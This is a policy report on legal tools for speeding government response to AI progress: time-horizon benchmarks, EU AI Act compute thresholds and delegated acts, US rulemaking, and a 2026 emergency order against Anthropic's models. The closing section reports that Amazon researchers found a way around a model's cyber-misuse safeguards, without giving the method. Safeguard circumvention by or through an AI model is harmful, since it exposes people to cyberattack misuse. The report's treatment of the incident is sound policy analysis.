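# Legal mechanisms for speeding up government response to fast AI progress

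## Where the time goes between a new AI capability and a binding rule

Governments make their most important binding rules by passing laws, and a major law usually takes years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, contrasts the years it takes to draft, negotiate and implement legislation with AI capabilities that improve significantly from month to month. Legal scholars call the general difficulty the pacing problem, meaning that the way legal institutions are built keeps them behind technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma of 1980, the problem that a government can steer a technology early on, before it can tell what the effects will be, but by the time they are clear the technology is entrenched and hard to change. In the survey behind *Governing rapid technological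 change* (2025), most respondents, who were experts on European AI policy, thought AI development would outstrip governments' regulatory capacity over the next decade, and rated that outcome very undesirable.

Lawmakers can do part of the work of responding to a new AI capability in advance. They can delegate power to change a rule, provide for emergency orders, enact rules that take effect only when a measured condition is met, put expiry dates on laws, and fund staff and testing. How much these measures help depends on which steps cause the delay.

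### The five steps of response time

Response time runs from when a capability or danger appears to when the companies concerned comply with a binding measure. It includes five steps: detecting the change, deciding what to do, adopting the measure in law, complying with it, and waiting for any litigation to end.

Detecting a new AI capability is often slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model on its standard tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and it skips some releases because it lacks capacity. Models that a company doesn't release are harder to assess. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic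 in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Such access still depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Developers can also be slow to notice what their own systems have done, as some of the 2026 incidents involving AI agents showed.

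Deciding means judging whether the change calls for a response, and which one. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research, so officials may have the relevant finding for some time before they can use it. Adoption turns the decision into law. Compliance takes further time because legislators usually give companies, and sometimes the regulator, a transition period. Litigation may add no delay, but it can add years if a court suspends the rule while hearing a challenge, or strikes it down and leaves the government to begin again.

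The steps overlap, so adding up their five durations tends to overstate the total time. For example, a company can start preparing while legislators are still negotiating, and a lawsuit can begin before the first deadline.

### Measuring the other side of the race

Comparing legal delay with AI progress requires a rate of progress, which usually comes from the task horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, times them, and runs each model six times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the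 value of t at which p is one half. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a computer can check the answer.

The doubling time is how long such a measure takes to double if its trend holds. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at about seven months since 2019, possibly getting shorter from 2024. The more recent figure is about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which describes a report by MIT Technology Review.

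The horizons themselves have become hard to measure reliably. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The suite had few long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced it in January, 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. The figures for how long humans take on the tasks are also noisy. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

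On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

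For the comparison with legal delay, the growth rate of AI time horizons matters more than their length, and it is also less uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's harder tasks may also have drawn stronger human testers, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

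### The AI Act as a worked example

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, took about 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022 and reached a deal with the European Parliament on 9 December 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, Parliament voted in March 2024 and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

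Dividing a delay by the doubling time gives its length in doublings. The table shows the result for the stages of the Act, as a guide to how many doublings would pass during the same stages of a future law that moved at the same speed.

| Stretch of time | Months | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to Council position | 19.5 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
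| Council position to political deal | 12 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Political deal to entry into force | 8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Proposal to entry into force | 39 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Objection period for a delegated act | 3 to 6 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The last row anticipates one of the mechanisms. Under the Act the Commission can change certain details by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. (Drafting the measure takes time as well, and the row leaves that out.)

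These numbers are very sensitive to the doubling time, since 9.8 doublings lengthen the horizon almost 900-fold and 5.6 doublings lengthen it about 50-fold. Nobody can be confident that a trend measured over a few years will continue at either rate for another 39 months, so the table supports only the conclusion that several doublings fit in the time an ordinary major law takes and about one fits in an objection period.

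The 39 months also cover only one of the five steps. They begin after the Commission had a text and end before anybody had to comply. Duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents, began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That is 63 months after the proposal, or about 16 doublings at four months each. Rules for high-risk systems will take longer, because a 2026 amendment moved their start to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those embedded in products.

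The EU legislature moved much faster on that amending law. The Council took its position on 13 March 2026, agreed a text with Parliament on 7 May and gave final approval on 29 June, three and a half months in all. The original Act took more than 17 months to get from the Council's position to final approval. The amendment was far narrower, and it mostly gave companies more time, which is easier to agree on. Still, much of the original delay evidently came from the law's breadth and the disputes over its contents, not from procedure alone.

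### A doubled benchmark is not a doubled danger

A task horizon measures success on a particular set of tasks, so the table does not show how much more dangerous AI becomes while legislators deliberate. Horizons also vary by field. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software, largely because models perceive screens poorly.

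The doublings also do not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them, but that difficulty climbs steadily for longer tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

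Danger also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards its developer has added, and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. Changes in horizon scores can therefore overstate or understate changes in danger. Several doublings in the coding time horizon might leave some risks roughly unchanged, while a model that can almost carry out a serious cyberattack may need only a fraction of a doubling to succeed. This is one reason legal triggers based on horizon scores would be open to dispute.

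### Five mechanisms, and the argument for them

Each of the five mechanisms shortens different steps.

- Delegated power is authority that a legislature gives to an executive body to make or change binding rules within stated limits, and it shortens adoption.
- An emergency order is a binding instruction to a named company or class of companies, which a government issues without the usual notice and consultation because of urgent danger; it shortens adoption, and often compliance too, since it can demand action at once.
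- A standby rule is one that the legislature enacts in full but that has no effect until a stated condition, the trigger, is met, so that adoption is over before the danger arrives and the decision shrinks to a finding of fact.
- A sunset clause ends a law, power or order on a set date unless somebody renews it, which can shorten the decision to act, because a temporary measure is easier to accept, and also the wait before anyone revisits a rule that has gone stale.
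- Public capacity is the staff, access to models, tests, legal templates and rehearsed procedures that let a government use its powers, and it shortens detection and decision above all.

None of them does much about litigation, and some of them invite it.

The case for legal mechanisms that speed up government response rests on three premises: that AI capability can change materially in the time it ordinarily takes to make a binding rule, that governments can do part of that work in advance, and that doing so is less harmful than acting late. All three must hold, and each rests on a different kind of evidence.

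Benchmarks and real-world use can both be used to measure whether AI capability changes materially during the delay. Recent evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself, but outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning because of redactions.

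Naam argues against this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that companies have published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

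His objection weakens forecasts of imminent superintelligence more than it weakens the premise. Even if the true doubling time were a year, slower than either figure in the table, a law that took 39 months would span more than three doublings. That is a roughly ninefold increase, which is material on most readings of the word. A six-month delay would span only half a doubling, and the premise looks much weaker over that period. The premise therefore gives more reason to speed up major statutes than to cut a few weeks from a procedure that already takes months.

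To judge whether governments can complete the slow steps toward a binding rule in advance, we need to know what statutes permit, how long officials took when they used comparable powers, and whether prepared procedures worked. AI benchmarks provide little evidence on these questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, recommends that policymakers set up ways to adapt regulatory thresholds over time, including ways to replace the metric itself. The *International AI Safety Report* shows why the metric matters. Several current rules identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, and legal duties or presumptions apply above a set threshold. Developers can now also improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs, after training is over. A regulator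 who may adjust only the training threshold is unprepared for this change.

Legislators can settle in advance who may act, by what procedure and within what limits. Some of the detecting and deciding will still have to wait until a capability exists, because they cannot collect evidence about it before then.

The comparison between the harms of acting too early and too late has the weakest evidence of the three. Bommasani and colleagues discuss what an earlier edition of the international report called the "evidence dilemma", in which measures adopted early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. They report that experts disagreed over whether society-wide harm was decades away or could come within months. Researchers can count compliance costs, false alarms and court defeats from records,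 but they have to estimate the harm of responding too late to something that has not happened from models, simulations and comparisons with other industries.

The answer probably also depends on the mechanism. If a government hires evaluators and the danger never comes, it loses the money it spent on their salaries. If it orders a company to withdraw a model that turns out to be harmless, the company loses its product, its customers lose a service, and judges will be more sceptical of the next order.

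## Delegated power to change a threshold without a new law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets a threshold for training computation, or compute threshold, which the European Commission can change without a new law from the EU legislature. The Commission has had this power since 1 August 2024, but as of late November 2026 it had not changed the threshold.

### What the Commission can change

Article 51 defines a class of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. A model belongs to the class if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because testing every model would take a long time, the article also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) across all stages.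 This is the systemic-risk presumption. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

Providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the models' risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The law firm Steptoe explains that a provider can dispute the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, but the duties continue to apply if the Commission rejects the argument. Companies plan their hardware well ahead, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects them to estimate a model's training computation before a large training run starts and to notify it if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A change to the threshold would therefore also affect models that companies are still planning.

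The third paragraph of Article 51 delegates this power to the European Commission. In the version on the Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and add benchmarks or indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The paragraph contains no review date and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, no formula for adjusting the number automatically. The Commission must act when an update is necessary, but it also judges whether one is.

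The Commission can raise or lower the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP and add capability tests. The provision granting this power does not expressly allow it to replace training computation with another measure, and the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. This limit matters for inference, the computation used when a trained model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, found that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to it. In the study's example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that tries many answers or reasons at greater length. The study also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts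 of existing ones. A Commission worried about such models would want to lower the threshold or add a benchmark, but most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold.

### The procedure and its length

The Commission has to use a delegated act, which follows the steps in Article 97. Before adopting one, it must consult experts chosen by each member state. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as these experts and can send their own experts to the meetings, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation*. They can therefore raise problems while the text is still easy to change. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.

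Once the Commission has adopted the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, and the objection period of three to six months begins. Either institution can block the act by objecting, for which Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council a qualified majority. Neither can amend it. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. As the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 97* confirms, Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation at any time, though delegated acts already in force remain valid. (The delegation runs for renewable terms of five years.)

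The Act sets no time limit for the work before adoption, but comparable cases suggest that it takes roughly six months to a year. The 2026 law that amended the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt some delegated acts on AI in regulated products by 2 August 2027. That is about a year after the law entered into force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission published a draft delegated act on researchers' access to data in October 2024 and adopted it in July 2025. It entered into force that October.

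The table gives a realistic range. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computation behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The estimate comes from *Trends in AI*, the research organisation's dashboard on the inputs to AI development.

| Stage of a change to the threshold | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, consultation and adoption | 6 months | 12 months |
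| Objection period | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | 9 months | 18 months |
| Growth of frontier training runs in that time | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |

The quick case assumes that officials already have a new threshold in mind and meet little resistance. Even then, the task horizon would double more than twice during the process if it doubled every four months. In the slow case, a tenfold increase in the threshold would be out of date relative to the frontier before it took effect.

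These durations also limit how often the threshold can change. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that governments revisit their thresholds and accounting standards every three to six months. The Commission could review the evidence that often, but it could not complete a change each time because the objection period alone normally takes three months.

How much time delegation saves depends on the kind of law it replaces. The Commission proposed the amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. A delegated act takes three to six months from the same starting point, when the Commission has finished its own text. Delegation therefore saves about three years compared with the original Act, but only two to five months compared with a narrow law that the institutions want to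 pass quickly. They had a strong reason to hurry in 2026, because the rules they wanted to postpone were due to start that August. A delegated act also avoids reopening the rest of the statute for bargaining.

### More than two years without a change

The Commission began discussing an update to the threshold fairly early. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national representatives sit. Rapid advances had made the threshold look outdated. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut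 the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital rules.

In October 2025 the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts, including one on compute thresholds. The Commission says the Centre worked closely with the AI Office on the studies between September 2024 and June 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the threshold was on the Commission's list of priorities for 2026, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. A measure on the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models was at the top of the list. The note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside.

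Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. In July the legislature amended the AI Act and gave the Commission two new delegated powers, but it did not change the threshold of 10^25. The Commission's copy of the Act still had that figure in late November.

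By then, the Commission had held the power for about 28 months, enough time for three quick procedures or one slow one with ten months to spare. The length of the procedure therefore cannot explain why the threshold is unchanged. The Commission had not reached a decision, and delegated power does little to speed up a response when the institution holding it has not decided what to do.

The Commission has moved quickly when using its separate power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it could first enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Sending a request is much easier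 than adopting a new threshold because the Commission needs no one else's consent and does not have to take a position on which models are dangerous.

The Commission also had reasons to wait. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. If the threshold changed every year, companies would find it harder to know their duties before a long training run. Leaving it alone may also have done little harm to safety, because a threshold that is too low still covers the most powerful models. It also covers many weaker ones, and their developers bear most of the burden. The record therefore gives little indication of how the Commission would act if a new danger required it to lower the threshold.

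### How much a higher threshold would help

Whether 10^25 FLOP is too low depends on the purpose of the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so under that definition the threshold should rise as those models improve. If the purpose is to catch every model that could do serious harm, the threshold should stay where it is or even fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

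The number of models above the threshold matters in either case, because the AI Office has to supervise them all. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models from 12 developers that it estimates at 10^25 FLOP or more, and 22 others that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The list stops at mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for late 2026. The estimates are also rough, because Epoch often infers the computation from benchmark scores when developers disclose little. In its own checks, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

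Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models. Only two are above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If the estimates are right, a tenfold rise in the threshold in mid-2025 would have freed the other 23 from the presumption. Those 23 include both listed models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which helps to explain the French position.

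This relief would not last long. If the threshold starts level with the largest training run, such runs grow fivefold a year, and the Commission raises the threshold tenfold, the largest run would catch up in log 10 / log 5 years, or about 17 months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses a slower rate, a doubling every six months, at which catching up would take about 20 months.

A slow procedure shortens the time a new threshold stays above the largest training run. If officials set the threshold at ten times the compute of the largest run and then took nine months to bring it into force, only eight months would be left before a run reached it. The actual threshold is already far below the largest run. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a new threshold of 10^26 would already have been passed.

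Forecasts of the number of models lead to a similar conclusion. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, it would then have more than twice as many models to supervise as Epoch AI counted above 10^25 in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 if past trends continue, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The number grows quickly in all three scenarios.

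Legislators could avoid repeated updates by setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run, such as one tenth. In Epoch's median scenario, developers would release only 11 notable models a year above that threshold by 2030, whereas the total number of models above 10^26 would reach 235. But a provider could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on competitors' training runs, which companies often keep secret. A dangerous model would also drop out of the presumption once other companies had trained much larger ones, even though it would be no safer.

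*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a Joint Research Centre study, examines how to measure training computation, verify what companies declare, and keep the threshold useful. It proposes regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the evidence on an ongoing basis. A fixed review would address the main weakness in the record so far, because it would require officials to decide whether to change the threshold. The study does not represent the Commission's position, but the Commission could adopt such a timetable without any change to the Act.

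More frequent updates would not improve the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that existing regimes rely on companies' self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

### Designating a single model

The Commission can apply the extra duties to a single worrying model without changing the general threshold. Articles 51 and 52 let it designate the model by decision, however much computation was used to train it. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must give its facts and reasons.

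The Commission then assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the quality and size of the training data, the computation used, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of business and private users. The recital behind these criteria, reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, calls for an overall assessment. No single criterion has to be met. For models underlying AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, though it describes its views on agents as preliminary.

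This route can be much faster than a delegated act because it requires no consultation of 27 governments and has no objection period. The Commission still has to collect evidence, give reasons and hear the provider. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. METR needs only one to two weeks to run its standard tasks, so testing need not be the slowest part, but an evaluator that has to negotiate access or build tests for an unfamiliar danger will need longer. The Act sets no deadline, and no case has been completed, so any estimate of the total time would be a guess.

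Individual designation also helps with the problem that *Beyond Training* describes. If a company trained a model with 10^24 FLOP and made it highly capable by using a lot of computation at inference, the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still designate the model. A general threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover many harmless ones.

The disadvantage of designation is that officials have to build a separate case for each model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider with objective, detailed and new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, and again six months after each refusal. Because developers replace their leading models several times a year, the AI Office could spend much of its effort defending decisions about models that few people still use. Designation therefore works best for exceptional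 cases, with the general threshold covering the rest.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk class and keep it up to date. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced the designation of any individual model.

### Agencies and legislatures in the US states

California nearly adopted a fixed timetable for updating a threshold. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that the state legislature passed in 2024, would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the bill left revision of the threshold to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency was to issue a new compute figure by 1 January 2027 and then every year. If it missed the first deadline, the original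 figure would remain until it acted.

The bill did not let the agency remove the $100 million condition, which would have changed only with inflation. The amount of computation that a money threshold allows rises as chips improve. Epoch estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, but this is far slower than the fivefold growth of frontier training runs. The condition would also have exempted any model that was cheap to train, however dangerous.

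Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that it selected models by cost and size, when smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The agency could not have used its power to fix this, because it could change the amount of computation in the test but not replace computation with another measure. The later recommendation from Bommasani and colleagues would close this gap.

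SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed a year later, gives less power to an agency. It also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must assess every year whether the law's main definitions are out of date and recommend changes to the legislature. The department can recommend a new metric or a new number, but only the legislature can adopt either. If the department made a recommendation in January and the governor signed the resulting bill in the autumn, the change would normally take effect the following January. That is no slower than a typical delegated act in the EU, but the legislature has to make time for the bill. An urgency bill, which takes effect immediately, needs a two-thirds majority.

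New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, also sets its threshold in the statute. The amended act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make regulations. A general power like this usually lets an agency specify how companies must comply, but not change a number in the statute's definitions unless the statute expressly allows it.

### Ordinary and interim federal rules

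Federal agencies in the United States normally change binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal, typically allows 30 to 60 days for public comments, considers them, publishes a final rule with its reasons, and usually waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. For significant rules, the White House can take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final version. At full length, these periods add up to about nine months, not counting the time to draft the rule or analyse the comments.

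In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. If frontier training runs grew fivefold each year, they would become 625 times larger in four years. Most of the 16 rules were more complicated than a change to one number, so a simple update should fall near the quick end of the range.

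The federal government has tried once to set a reporting threshold for AI models in this way, and it did not finish. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations and told the Secretary of Commerce to define a lasting one and keep it up to date. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on regular reporting in September 2024, almost 11 months later, but had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

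An interim final rule is quicker than an ordinary rule because it takes effect before the agency considers comments. The agency still has to write the rule and get it through any internal review, so it mainly saves the time spent on the comment period, responding to comments and waiting at the end. Most agencies can issue one only if Congress has exempted the subject or if they have "good cause" to skip the usual steps, an exception that courts read narrowly.

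Congress has exempted export controls from the usual requirement to seek public comment before issuing a rule. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Framework as an interim final rule, restricting exports of advanced chips and of the trained parameters of some models above 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the bureau could adjust the framework's scope later. The bureau invited comments until 15 May, the day companies had to start complying with most of the requirements. On 13 May the department, by then under a new administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

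## Emergency action under laws written for other purposes

The AI Diffusion Framework was a general rule that an agency made quickly. It applied to every exporter whose chips or models it covered, including companies the agency had never heard of, and gave them about four months before most requirements began. An emergency order, by contrast, binds only the company or class of companies it names. Because officials write it for a case they already know about, they can draft it in hours and demand action the same day.

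On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under a law that Congress had written to control exports. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting access to a private company's model.

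### Ten days from voluntary review to a binding order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners.

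The section on these reviews states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. A later section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce's power over exports was one of them. The framework was not due until 1 August.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

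Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company's source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at about 5:30 p.m. according to Axios, or 5:21 according to Anthropic. Some accounts, including the Atlantic Council's, describe the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the order, but in Axios' timeline that deadline was given in the earlier phone call. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

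Anthropic complied less than five hours after receiving the order, and just over a day after Amazon's first call. If the task horizon doubles every four months, a day is less than a hundredth of the doubling time. But the order did not speed up detection. A private company found the problem after the government had taken part in weeks of testing.

### Why a ban on foreign users became a shutdown for everyone

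In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model. The requirement applied to any destination worldwide "until further notice", according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The restriction covered foreign nationals living in the United States, except permanent residents, and therefore included some of Anthropic's own staff.

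Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many people reach a model indirectly, through an application programming interface (API) that lets other companies build it into their own software, so a question on the login page would not have been enough. One business account may serve employees of many nationalities, or automated agents that pass on requests without anyone choosing a model. The law firm advised companies to trace all such connections, which would take far longer than an evening.

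Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, the company would have had difficulty complying that night with a narrower shutdown. With a few weeks' notice, it might have verified some American customers and kept serving them, so part of the damage came from the speed of the order.

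### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but did not give the evidence for it, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", wrote on social media that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company had failed.

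Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that if governments recalled models for failures this small, no leading developer could release a new one. Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to define the process and technical facts to justify each use.

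Anthropic's later tests supported the claim about other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including some of Anthropic's own smaller and older ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the results. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's reaction was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end.

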